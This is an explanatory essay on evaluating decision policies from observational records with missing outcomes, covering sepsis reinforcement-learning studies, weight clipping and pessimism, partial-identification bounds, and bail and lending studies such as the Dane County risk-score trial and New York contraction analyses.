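These problems became well known through research on sepsis. Intensive-care doctors treat sepsis with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses remain uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) chose doses using reinforcement learning, which learns sequences of decisions from their eventual rewards. Its system sorted patients into 750 states and chose every four hours among 25 combinations of doses, one of which was to give neither treatment.

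A series of decisions makes weighting much harder, because the weight of a patient's record is the product of the weights at every step. An average stay in the sepsis data lasted 13 four-hour periods. If doctors had an even chance of withholding treatment in each period, only one patient in 8,192 would go untreated for all 13, and that patient's record would have a weight of 8,192.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined how such evaluations can go wrong, using records of 19,275 sepsis patients and a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. With plain weights, the estimated values were many orders of magnitude outside that range. Dividing by the total weight made the values believable, but the policy of never treating anyone then seemed to beat every other policy, including the doctors' own.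 This was the same error as the 5% error in the invented hospital, because the only records that matched the policy all the way through belonged to patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and those patients were at low risk to begin with.

The learned policy had little support in the data either. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments it recommended, and they stayed for 3.7 periods on average, compared with 13 overall. Gottesman and colleagues use "effective sample size" to mean this simple count of matching patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Estimates from fitted models were steady but far too optimistic. They put the learned policy's value at about 70, when a value of 50 would already mean that nobody died.

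The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so treatment looked bad, and there were almost no records to show that withholding it was worse. Researchers also commonly checked a policy by plotting mortality against the gap between the dose a patient got and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed, but this didn't show that the learned policy was good. The plot had the same shape for a policy of never treating, because sicker patients get higher doses.

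Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found the same warning sign in the published evaluation of the AI Clinician. In most of its 500 runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They argued that weighting lets a policy avoid being evaluated on hard cases. If doctors treat a very sick patient correctly and the patient dies anyway, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of a policy that would have chosen differently.

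Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug estimate used only the healthiest patients, and denied that the AI Clinician's own score had the same flaw, because on average the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. However, a policy's score can depend on a few unusual patients even if the policy doesn't recommend inaction. The 25 matching records in the earlier study suggest that this can happen to any learned policy that differs much from what doctors do. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues also fairly pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had tested their reconstruction only on patients who received both treatments, which leaves out the decision whether to start one.

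*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* left out statistical off-policy evaluation because it could give a misleadingly high score to a policy of never treating critical patients. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) used more than 17,000 evaluation experiments to argue that the whole field needs reassessment, partly because studies rarely compared their policies with simple baselines.

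Not all newer policies neglect the sickest patients. The policy in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) recommended minimal intervention for milder cases, and moderate fluids with selective use of vasopressors for severe ones. Patients whose care was closer to its recommendations tended to recover better, though the paper presents this only as an association.

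### Clipping the weights

The simplest response to extreme weights is to cap, or clip, them. With a cap of 20, each of the two untreated severe patients in the invented hospital counts as 20 people instead of 100. If none, one or both of them did badly, the estimate is 4%, 6% or 8%, instead of 4%, 14% or 24%. The estimate varies much less, but if half of severe patients would do badly without treatment, it is about 8 points too low on average. Clipping reduces variance by giving less weight to the patients for whom inaction is most dangerous, so it makes inaction look safer.

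Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) used a cap of this kind in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. A language model proposes doses that a clinician might choose, and a separate model picks the one with the highest estimated value. They limited the weight at each step to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of steps hit a limit. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's advantage over the clinicians was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300.

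But the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients, and a single patient had two-thirds of the total weight. A policy of choosing doses at random scored −1.498, which is worse than if every patient had died. Pei and colleagues are somewhat reassured that a fitted outcome model also rated their policy above the clinicians. However, the doubly robust estimate uses the same model, so the two are not independent, and so few effective patients can do little to correct the model's errors. There is still very little evidence from weighting, eight years after Gottesman and colleagues counted 25 matching patients.

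### Asking about a policy the records support

Another response is to evaluate only policies close to what doctors already do, as Gottesman and colleagues recommend. The invented hospital could evaluate a policy of no longer treating mild patients but treating severe ones as before. The untreated mild patients would keep their weight of 5, every severe patient would have a weight of 1, and the effective sample size would rise from 42 to 238.

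A more general version multiplies the odds of no treatment by a fixed number for every patient. If doctors doubled those odds, they would leave about 33% of mild patients and 2% of severe ones untreated. No weight could exceed 2, and the effective sample size would be about 917 out of 1,000. This method, which statisticians call an incremental propensity score intervention, does not require overlap. If doctors always treat some kind of patient, the odds of no treatment are zero and stay zero when doubled, so the new policy always treats those patients too. However, the estimate describes only a modest shift toward inaction, so doctors can use it to judge whether to treat somewhat less often, but not to predict what would happen if they stopped treating.

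Recent studies use versions of this idea. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds policies from the treatments that doctors most often choose for each kind of patient. On records of rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, these policies had stronger statistical support than ones from reinforcement learning. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) evaluates a softened policy that follows the learned recommendation most of the time and otherwise acts as doctors did, and it reports the effective sample size with each result.

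Pei and colleagues did something similar with 571 patients at a second hospital, mixing each policy with the local doctors' behavior until the weights met fixed limits. Their policy's advantage over the doctors shrank to 0.058, and the interval included zero. After mixing, a policy that chose doses at random scored 0.330, the same as the doctors. The mixing removed the absurd scores, but it probably also made the policies too similar to tell apart.

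Tamano's method, DOLCE, keeps the original target policy and relies on overlap at an earlier time. Suppose doctors treat every severe patient, but an hour earlier some of those patients looked just like others who turned out to be mild and went untreated. DOLCE calculates the chance of no treatment from the patient's earlier condition. This chance can be above zero even when the chance given the current condition is zero. DOLCE then uses the untreated patients, weighted using the chance based on their earlier condition, to correct an outcome model.

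The correction works only if the model's error does not depend on the patient's current condition, given the earlier condition and the treatment. In the invented hospital, the faulty model was right about mild patients and 40 points too low for severe ones. DOLCE would find no error among the untreated mild patients, make no correction and report 6%. The method helps when the model is wrong about both groups by the same amount, but no one can check this from the records if every severe patient was treated.

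In simulations, DOLCE's error stayed close to zero as overlap failed for more cases, while the standard estimators got worse. However, the standard simulation setup had the structure that DOLCE needs built into it. Tamano also used DOLCE to evaluate a vasopressor policy on intensive-care records, with success defined as adequate blood pressure an hour later. All four methods estimated a success rate of about 95%. The effective sample size after weighting was 13,676 out of 16,043, so overlap was mostly good and the test could not show whether DOLCE helps when overlap is poor.

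### Does pessimism favor inaction?

The methods so far estimate the value of a policy that someone has already chosen. When a learning system instead searches for the best policy, it tends to pick decisions whose values it has overestimated, and the largest overestimates occur where records are scarce. *Pessimism* guards against this. The system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate, then picks the decision with the highest remaining value.

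Suppose that among the original 200 severe patients, 59 of the 198 who received treatment did badly, or about 30%, and neither of the two untreated patients did. A system that compared these rates would choose not to treat, much like the early sepsis policies. A pessimistic system would compare the highest rates reasonably consistent with the data. With 95% confidence bounds, these are about 36% with treatment and 78% without, so it would treat.

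The same arithmetic can favor inaction. If doctors had treated only two of 200 similar patients and both had done well, a pessimistic system would recommend leaving such patients untreated. Pessimism therefore favors whatever the logging policy did often, whether that was acting or holding back. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes pessimism as staying within the distribution of the existing data. Systems that can experiment often do the opposite and give uncertain options a bonus so that they try them more often.

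Lending is different because the value of refusing is known. Take the lender from earlier, which gains 10 from a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default. Of its 20 loans to a new kind of applicant, two defaulted, so the estimated profit is 4 per loan. But the data are also consistent with a default rate of about 28%, at which the lender would lose about 7 per loan. Refusing earns exactly zero, so a pessimistic lender refuses. When the payoff of inaction is known and the payoff of acting is not, pessimism favors inaction, and can do so even when acting would be profitable.

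Pessimism has strong but limited theoretical support. A pessimistic system selects a policy that falls short of any alternative by at most the uncertainty about that alternative. If the records cover a good policy well, the system will therefore find one nearly as good, even if the records cover other policies badly. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that, in a standard simplified setting, no method can do much better with the same data. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) leaves open whether pessimism is the best approach in general. The guarantee is also weak for a good policy that nobody has tried. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic system avoids poorly recorded decisions even when their true value may be high.

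The AI Clinician used a cruder safeguard, which removed rarely recorded actions from its choices. In 237 of the 750 patient states, its recommendation still matched 5% or less of doctors' recorded decisions. Li and colleagues favor systems that explicitly abstain when the data give too little support, which leaves the decision with the doctor instead of defaulting to treatment or inaction.

None of these safeguards corrects for an unobserved confounder. A pessimistic system penalizes decisions with few records, but even thousands of records can give a biased estimate if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the data. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of poorly supported actions, and acknowledges that the method cannot remove this bias.

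Deciding when to start a drug poses the same difficulty, because it depends on the value of waiting. The 2025 OVISS study used records of more than 14,000 patients with septic shock to learn when to begin vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. It projected that following the learned timing would reduce the odds of death by 19%. A commentary, *ABC'S of AI*, explains how to judge such a result with an E-value, which measures how strong an unobserved confounder would have to be to account for an effect. In its example the E-value is 1.46, which means that a factor that made vasopressin about one and a half times as likely, and death less likely by the same ratio, could produce the whole apparent benefit.

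## Bounding the missing outcomes instead of guessing them

*Partial identification* replaces a single estimate with the full range of answers consistent with the data. In the simplest version, an analyst assumes that every hidden outcome was bad, then that every one was good, and reports the range between the two results. The economist Charles Manski developed these worst-case bounds around 1990.

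Of the 100 applicants who look identical on file, a loan officer accepted 60, and 6 of those defaulted. If all 40 refused applicants would have repaid, the default rate for the whole group is 6%. If all 40 would have defaulted, it is 46%. For the lender that gains 10 on a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default, lending to everyone would bring in between −17.6 and 6.4 per applicant. Both the true default rate of 18% and the misleading 10% seen among borrowers alone fall between 6% and 46%.

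The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the outcomes are hidden. Even a range this wide can help a court avoid a bad decision. In the bail example, judges released 60 of the 100 defendants with long records, and 4 missed court, so the true rate for the whole group is between 4% and 44%. A model trained on the released defendants gave an estimate of 6.7%. If a court planned to release everyone below 15%, the range would have shown that its records did not support releasing this group.

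Choosing between two decision rules requires knowing only the difference between their error rates. That difference can be much easier to bound than either error rate, because two rules usually treat many cases the same way.

### A trial of risk scores in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release a person without a deposit or demand cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for release or bail.

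A computer calculated the recommendation in every case, but judges saw it in only a random half. In every case they also had other information, which included unobserved confounders. In a talk with the same title, co-author Imai (2025) mentions the police officer's affidavit and what a defense lawyer says about the person's family and job.

Here, setting bail hides what people would have done if released without it. Some people pay bail and go free, but the records show only whether they committed a crime after paying.

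The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases, so Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method. The judges and the formula compared as follows.

| | Judge without scores | Judge with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge released, formula recommended bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
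| Judge set bail, formula recommended release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Both chose bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Judges disagreed with the formula in 30% of cases when they could not see its recommendation and in 24% when they could. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but agreeing with the formula more often improves decisions only if the formula is right.

### Why the difference is known when the error rates are not

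A judge can make two kinds of error. A *missed offense* is releasing someone who then commits a new crime, and a *needless restriction* is setting bail for someone who would not have committed one. The records show every missed offense but not which restrictions were needless.

The counts in Imai's slides show what this means for the two groups of cases. (The slides record a new crime in 28% of cases and the published paper in 25%, so the figures below only illustrate the reasoning.)

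| | Judge without scores | Judge with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Released, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Possible error rate | 22.4% to 47.6% | 21.3% to 46.9% |

The two ranges at the bottom overlap almost entirely. But a lottery decided which cases came with scores, so the share of people who would commit no crime if released is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Suppose that share is 60%. Judges without scores released 52.4% of all defendants and saw no new crime from them, so they must have needlessly restricted the other 7.6%. Judges with scores needlessly restricted 6.9%. If the share is 70% instead, the figures are 17.6% and 16.9%, and the difference is still 0.7 points.

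In general, the change in needless restrictions equals the change in correct releases with the sign reversed. (The published paper has the wrong sign in the line before its first theorem, but the theorem is correct.) Adding the fall in needless restrictions to the 1.1-point fall in missed offenses gives about 1.7 points fewer errors with the scores. With about 950 cases in each group, chance would typically produce a difference of nearly 4 points, so this drop is not evidence that the scores helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant change in the misclassification rate or in either kind of error.

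The two kinds of error need not count equally. Let *l* be the cost of a needless restriction when a missed offense costs 1. D’Amour shows that the difference in total cost can be written using two numbers that many organizations already track:

difference = (1 + l) × change in failure rate − l × change in release rate,

where the failure rate is the share of all cases that ended in a missed offense. D'Amour adds that the two costs often fall on different people. A lender bears the loss when a borrower defaults, while a good applicant bears most of the cost of a needless refusal.

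The result holds whatever the judges' reasons for their decisions, but it requires that the scores affect defendants only through those decisions. That assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant about a score and the defendant changed their behavior in response. The scores in one case also must not influence the judge's decisions in later cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible, but a judge could still gradually adopt the formula's way of assessing cases.

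### Comparing the judge with an algorithm that never decided

No group in the trial had its bail set by the formula alone. But the formula's recommendation is known for every case, so we can compare its total loss with the judge's by sorting cases by whether the two agreed.

Where the judge and the formula agreed, they made the same errors, so the difference in their losses is zero. Where the judge released someone and the formula recommended bail, the outcome is known. The formula avoids a loss of 1 if the person committed a crime and adds a loss of l if not.

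The uncertainty comes from the cases where the judge set bail and the formula would have released. If such a person would have offended, the formula costs 1 more than the judge. If not, the formula costs l less. The difference between the best and worst possibilities is therefore 1 + l for each of these cases, and the full range has a width of

(1 + l) × P(judge took the hiding decision, algorithm would take the revealing one).

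D'Amour derives the same expression from the more general formula of Ben-Michael and colleagues. In Dane County, 9.4% of cases without scores were of this kind, so with l = 1 the range is about 19 percentage points wide.

The position of the range matters as much as its width, and it depends on the 195 people whom the judge released against the formula's recommendation. Suppose 58 of them (30%) committed a new crime, which is about the rate in Imai's slides for everyone released without scores. With l = 1, the formula would have avoided 58 missed offenses and added 137 needless restrictions, for a net 79 extra errors. The 89 hidden cases could add or remove up to 89 errors. Across the 943 cases, the formula would therefore make between 10 fewer and 168 more errors than the judge, a difference in error rate of −1 to +18 percentage points.

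That range barely includes zero. But if a needless restriction is twice as bad as a missed offense, the formula's loss exceeds the judge's by between 38 and 305. This range is wider but excludes zero, so the judge does better whatever the 89 people would have done.

The real analysis gave a similar result. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone would impose substantially more needless bail than the judge, while the difference in missed offenses was generally not significant. Allowing for sampling error, they concluded that the judge was better when l was at least 1.78. They found no value of l between 0.01 and 100 at which they could conclude that the formula was better. The comparison was inconclusive for white defendants and for women.

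An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives results for other outcomes. For missed court dates, the judge was better once l reached 1.63. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35, so the judge was better even if a needless restriction is only about a third as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. Violent crime was rare, at 5% of cases, so a formula that recommends bail for more than a third of defendants can hardly avoid needless restrictions.

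The same data can test any algorithm whose decision can be computed from the case file. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the inputs to the risk scores and asked it to choose. It was also harsher than the judge and imposed more needless bail. This result is weak evidence about current models, and Llama 3 did not have the affidavit or the lawyer's account.

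All these comparisons are limited because they count bail as correct for anyone who would have offended after release, even if bail would not have prevented the crime. In Imai's slides, judges without scores gave bail to 238 people, 53 of whom committed a new crime anyway. Crediting bail only for crimes it prevented would require comparing what each person would do under both decisions, which generally takes stronger assumptions.

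### Why two groups narrow the range

The 19 points come from comparing the formula with judges who did not see the scores. The other half of the trial, in which judges did see them, also contains information about the people the formula would release. Because the trial was split at random, what we learn about these people in one half should also apply to the other.

Suppose a lender wants to know how many of 100 applicants accepted by an algorithm would default. It randomly assigns similar applicants to strict or lenient loan officers, with these invented results per 100:

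| | Repaid | Defaulted | Refused | Possible defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officers | 57 | 3 | 40 | 3 to 43 |
| Lenient officers | 55 | 15 | 30 | 15 to 45 |
| Both together | | | | 15 to 43 |

The lenient officers' loans show that at least 15 in 100 applicants would default. The strict officers' loans show that at least 57 in 100 would repay, so at most 43 would default. Combining the two bounds gives a narrower range than either group's loans give alone. D'Amour points out that this improves on the approach of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which used only the most lenient decision-maker.

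Without further assumptions, combining the two groups of loans can't make the range any narrower. Each applicant met only one officer, so nobody knows how many of the 57 good borrowers found by strict officers would also be among the 55 found by lenient ones.

In Dane County, judges set bail against the formula's recommendation in 7.4% of cases when they saw the scores and 9.4% when they did not. That difference alone narrows the 19-point range to at most about 15 points. Splitting cases by recorded features such as age and criminal history can narrow it further, because the more informative group may vary by type of defendant.

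### Limits on how different the hidden cases can be

Few organizations can run a trial, and worst-case bounds allow possibilities that nobody believes, such as every refused applicant defaulting. Rambachan and colleagues let the analyst rule out some of them. For people with the same recorded features,

overall rate = observed rate + hidden share × gap,

where the gap is how much higher the rate is among hidden cases than among observed ones. A gap of zero means no unobserved confounding. Allowing every possible gap gives the worst-case bounds. The analyst chooses a limit between these extremes and reports the range that follows.

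For the 100 applicants, the overall default rate is 10% + 0.4 × gap, where the gap is the refused applicants' default rate minus the borrowers'. If refused applicants are at least as likely to default as borrowers and at most twice as likely, the gap is between 0 and 10 points and the overall rate is between 10% and 14%. Lending to everyone then looks profitable, because the whole range is below the 16.7% cutoff. But 12 of the 40 refused applicants would have defaulted. Their 30% default rate is three times the borrowers' rate, so the true overall rate of 18% falls outside the range.

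This is why Rambachan and colleagues vary the limit instead of defending one value. Here, lending to everyone is safe as long as refused applicants are less than about 2.7 times as likely to default as borrowers. The lender can then ask its loan officers whether they are good enough at spotting bad risks to produce a gap that large.

The researchers applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The rest include applicants who turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor made a better one. With no assumptions, the default rate for all applicants could be from 0.7% to about 67%. Assuming that applicants without loans were one to two times as likely to default as borrowers, and ignoring recorded features, narrows the range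 to 2.0% to 3.3%.

A factor of two also left a useful range for the accuracy of a credit score. The score's mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted risk and what happened, was 0.143 with no confounding and between 0.138 and 0.182 with a factor of two. (These levels are puzzlingly high for loans that rarely default. Giving everyone a 2% risk would produce an error of about 0.02 among actual borrowers, so the changes are more informative than the levels.)

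The score was less accurate for applicants with below-median incomes, whose error was 0.169 compared with 0.136 for the rest. That difference remained until the analysis allowed people without loans to be 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. Even before that allowance, the AUC, another measure of accuracy, was almost the same for both income groups.

The assumption also affected who would get credit. Rambachan and colleagues built a cautious score that gave each applicant the highest risk consistent with a factor of two. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching from the ordinary score to the cautious one would change the decision for 10.1% of them.

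It is hard to know whether two is a reasonable factor. The Spanish lender that Kozodoi and colleagues studied could compare refused applicants with accepted ones only because it had approved some applicants at random. The refused applicants would have defaulted about twice as often. Part of that difference reflected information in their files, so the factor for people with identical files was probably smaller.

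Another kind of outcome can sometimes supply the limit. A refused mortgage applicant may have a credit card, and the lender can see whether they default on it. Suppose card and mortgage outcomes differ for 10% of borrowers, and the lender assumes the same rate for refused applicants. If 20% of the refused applicants default on their cards, between 10% and 30% would have defaulted on a mortgage.

### Smoothness where nobody took the revealing decision

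Bounds based on an observed rate for similar people do not help when every similar person received the decision that hides the outcome. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024) split the value of a target policy into two parts. They estimate the part with overlap using standard methods such as inverse propensity weighting. They bound the rest by assuming that average outcomes change only gradually with recorded features, the same assumption Valdrighi and colleagues made for refused applicants.

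In the invented hospital that treats all 200 severe patients, worst-case bounds put the rate of bad outcomes under "never treat" between 4% and 24%. Suppose the sickest patients doctors ever leave untreated are at severity grade 5 and have a 10% risk, and there are 50 severe patients at each grade from 6 to 9. If risk can change by at most 20 percentage points per grade, a grade 6 patient's risk without treatment is at most 30%, and a grade 9 patient's is at most 90%. The limit on how fast risk can change, which Khan and colleagues call L, determines the width of the final range.

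| Largest change in risk per grade | Bad outcomes under "never treat" |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 4% to 11% |
| 20 points | 4% to 16% |
| 30 points | 4% to 19.5% |
| No limit | 4% to 24% |

The true answer in that example was 14%, so a limit of 10 points would give a narrow range that excludes it. The hospital has no records that show the right limit beyond grade 5, but it can also assume that sicker patients never do better without treatment than milder ones. Every severe patient then has a risk of at least 10%, which raises the lower end of the range from 4% to 6%.

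Khan and colleagues found that these bounds are easy to compute even with many features. For each hidden patient, the highest possible risk is the smallest value of

estimated risk of a known patient + L × distance to that patient.

The lowest possible risk is calculated the same way, by subtraction. Comparing two patients whose outcomes are both hidden never tightens the bounds, so the calculation can skip those comparisons. In two partly simulated tests, the bounds contained the true value and were narrower than worst-case bounds, but an analyst still has to decide how to measure distance.

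### Are the ranges too wide to act on?

A manager can use bounds to decide whether to adopt a new rule if the range excludes zero. A range that includes zero, such as "between −1 and +18 points", may not give the manager an answer, which is a fair criticism of bounds. In Dane County, the data were enough to prefer the judge for many values of l, although nobody knew either side's error rate.

US employment law can require a firm to replace a selection procedure if another would serve its needs with less discriminatory effect. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* compares algorithms on their error rates in each of two groups and on the gap between the groups in how often they receive a given decision. An algorithm is on the *frontier* if no other does at least as well on all three measures and better on one. If the current algorithm is off the frontier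 for every possible set of missing outcomes, the method constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups, without widening the gap in decision rates, whatever the missing outcomes are.

An invented example shows how a replacement algorithm can be better whatever the missing outcomes are. An algorithm detains 100 defendants of type A and releases 100 of type B. Past judges released 80 of the As, of whom 8 offended, and 70 of the Bs, of whom 45 offended. The outcomes of the other 20 As and 30 Bs are unknown, so the algorithm makes between 117 and 167 errors. If it released the As and detained the Bs instead, it would make between 33 and 83. The swap removes at least 34 errors and at most 134. If both groups contain the same mix of types, the swap improves accuracy for each, and the gap in detention rates doesn't change because the number detained in each group stays the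 same. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026 and does not yet apply the method to real data.

The objection is strongest against proposals to take the revealing decision much more often, so bounds are much better for evaluating stricter rules than much looser ones. D'Amour recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the system was stricter than the officers, but there were no records for people the officers refused and the system would have lent to. Under the width formula, an algorithm that would release only people whom judges already release has a range of zero width, apart from sampling error. One that would release everyone in Dane County has a range of about 50 points when l = 1, because judges without scores set bail in 25% of cases.

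Someone still has to choose when the range includes zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues keep the judge's decision unless the algorithm would do better even in the worst case. Among simple rules based on the three risk scores, the one they chose followed the formula only for defendants with a warning for violence and fairly high scores on the other two risks. This rule lowered the worst-case misclassification rate by just 0.4 percentage points compared with never following the formula.

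Like a pessimistic learning system, that policy protects against a bad algorithm but can exclude a good one indefinitely. The 2024 version of the paper mentions another criterion, *minimax regret*, which minimizes the largest possible loss from having chosen wrongly. For the lender's 40 refused applicants, refusing everyone forgoes 10 per person if all would have repaid, and lending to everyone loses 50 per person if all would have defaulted. The lender minimizes its largest possible regret, at about 8.3 per person, by accepting one in six of them at random, and it would also learn whether the ones it accepts repay.

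## What differences between decision makers reveal

The lender with 40 refused applicants would have to risk lending to some of them to learn whether they repay. Many institutions already have some of this information because their staff decide similar cases differently. A lenient judge may release a defendant whom a strict judge would have detained, which creates a record of what the defendant does next. If the court assigns cases at random, the two judges' caseloads are alike, and the lenient judge's records show what some of the people the strict judge detained would have done if released.

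Few courts assign cases to judges by lottery, so researchers usually depend on *quasi-random assignment*, in which something unrelated to the case, such as a work schedule, determines who decides it.

### Contraction, step by step

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced *contraction*, which compares a model with human decision-makers without filling in any missing outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge hears 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 90 fail to return to court. A researcher wants to know how many defendants would fail to return if a model helped lower the release rate to 70%.

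1. The researcher leaves the judge's 100 detentions as they are.
2. The model ranks the 900 released defendants by risk.
3. The researcher moves the 200 riskiest from "released" to "detained", which leaves 700 released.
4. If 50 of the 90 failures are among those 200, 40 remain, so the failure rate is 40 in 1,000.
5. The researcher compares this with a stricter judge who really did release 700 of 1,000 similar defendants.

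| | Released | Failures per 1,000 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 90 |
| Lenient judge, plus 200 detentions at random | 700 | 70 |
| Stricter judge | 700 | 50 |
| Lenient judge, plus 200 detentions by the model | 700 | 40 |

The lenient judge released all 700 people in the last row, so every outcome counted is on record. The row for random detentions is a baseline, because any extra detention prevents some failures. The stricter judge does better than chance but worse than the model.

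The comparison holds even if judges act on things that are missing from the file, but it assumes that the two judges receive similar defendants and that release means the same thing in both courtrooms. If one judge releases people with electronic monitoring and the other without it, the same person might behave differently depending on which judge released them. The sample must also be large. With 1,000 cases per judge, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 9 failures, so the gap of 10 in the table would be weak evidence. Researchers therefore pool judges with similar release rates.

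Contraction also tests the model combined with the lenient judge. The 40 failures depend partly on that judge's 100 detentions, and a model working alone might have released some of those people. Suppose it would have released 30 of them and instead detained 30 others, who account for 3 of the 40 failures. That would leave 37 known failures and 30 people with unknown outcomes, so the model's total could be anywhere from 37 to 67, a range that includes the stricter judge's 50. The evidence favors adding the model's detentions to the lenient judge's, but does not show that the model should replace either judge.

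Contraction also cannot evaluate a release rate above that of the most lenient judge. If that judge released 900 people and detained 100, the researcher would need outcomes for 50 of those detained to simulate releasing 950. Mathioudakis, in *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, considers it a major drawback that the data must include judges at the release rate in question. The alternative in that draft works at any release rate, but it assumes that judges assess risk from recorded features alone. This reintroduces the assumption that outcomes are missing at random, which contraction was designed to avoid.

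### Bail hearings in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known use of contraction. It studies defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main outcome is missed court dates, which the paper calls "crime" for convenience. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

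The researchers trained a model on released defendants and tested it on about 111,000 other cases. To compare judges with similar caseloads, they grouped those who worked in the same courthouse on the same day of the week in the same month. Within these groups, defendants' recorded characteristics did not appear to vary with the judge's leniency.

The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The stricter group had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If the model had chosen the same number of extra detentions from the lenient judges' caseload, missed court dates would have fallen by 20.1%. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by detaining only 2.8 percentage points more defendants. Across all four stricter groups, the average reduction was 18.7% for the judges and 32.9% for the model.

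The stricter judges did worse because they did not detain the next-riskiest people. The second fifth of judges could have drawn all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from there. The rest were spread across the whole range of predicted risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the model's apparent success was due to the lenient judges, who might have been unusually good at spotting dangerous cases before the model assessed the rest. They trained a model only on people whom the lenient judges had released and used it to predict the behavior of people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges were better at screening, the predicted risks would have been too low, but they were about right.

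That result also suggests that the stricter judges gained little from what they saw in the courtroom. If they had used it to detain people who were riskier than their files indicated, the people they released would have done better than predicted. (The two effects could cancel out if lenient judges screened better but stricter ones screened more.) New York's judges do not seem to have been as good at spotting who would flee as the judges in the invented court described earlier, whose skill made a model trained on their decisions dangerous.

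### Where the 24.8% and 42.0% come from

The study's most quoted results go beyond contraction. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a policy in which the model ranks every defendant and the court releases the safest. Under this policy, the court could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.8% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 42.0% fewer people with the same number of missed court dates.

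This policy detains some risky people whom judges released and releases some people whom judges detained. Outcomes are known only for the first group. For each person in the second group, the researchers assumed the rate of missed court dates among released defendants with similar files. That estimate would be too low if a judge detained someone because of a gang tattoo that was not in the file, an example the paper itself gives.

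The researchers then tested how much the results depended on the estimates. Suppose the most lenient judges release 80 of 100 defendants whose predicted risk is 20%. Those judges' cases support a 20% rate for the 80 but provide no evidence about the other 20. The researchers gradually raised the assumed rate of missed court dates for defendants like the other 20 to 100%. Even then, the policy kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed court dates and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, or about 14% fewer missed court dates or about 19% fewer people in jail. The gains persist because most of them come from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released. Among the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, judges released nearly half, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

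The worst case covers only the missing outcomes. The simulation also assumes that judges would follow every recommendation, and no judge had used the model. Kleinberg and colleagues say that only a pilot could show its real effect. Judges may also have aims other than preventing missed court dates. In the simulation, ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also reduced rearrests for violent crime by 15%, but the Black and Hispanic share of the jail population rose from 88.9% to 90.1%. The researchers found that a different version of the ranking could reduce both that share and missed court dates.

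A similar analysis of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large US counties found smaller gains. Failure meant either a missed court date or a rearrest. The model could cut failures by 18.8% at the same release rate, or cut jailing by 24.5% at the same failure rate.

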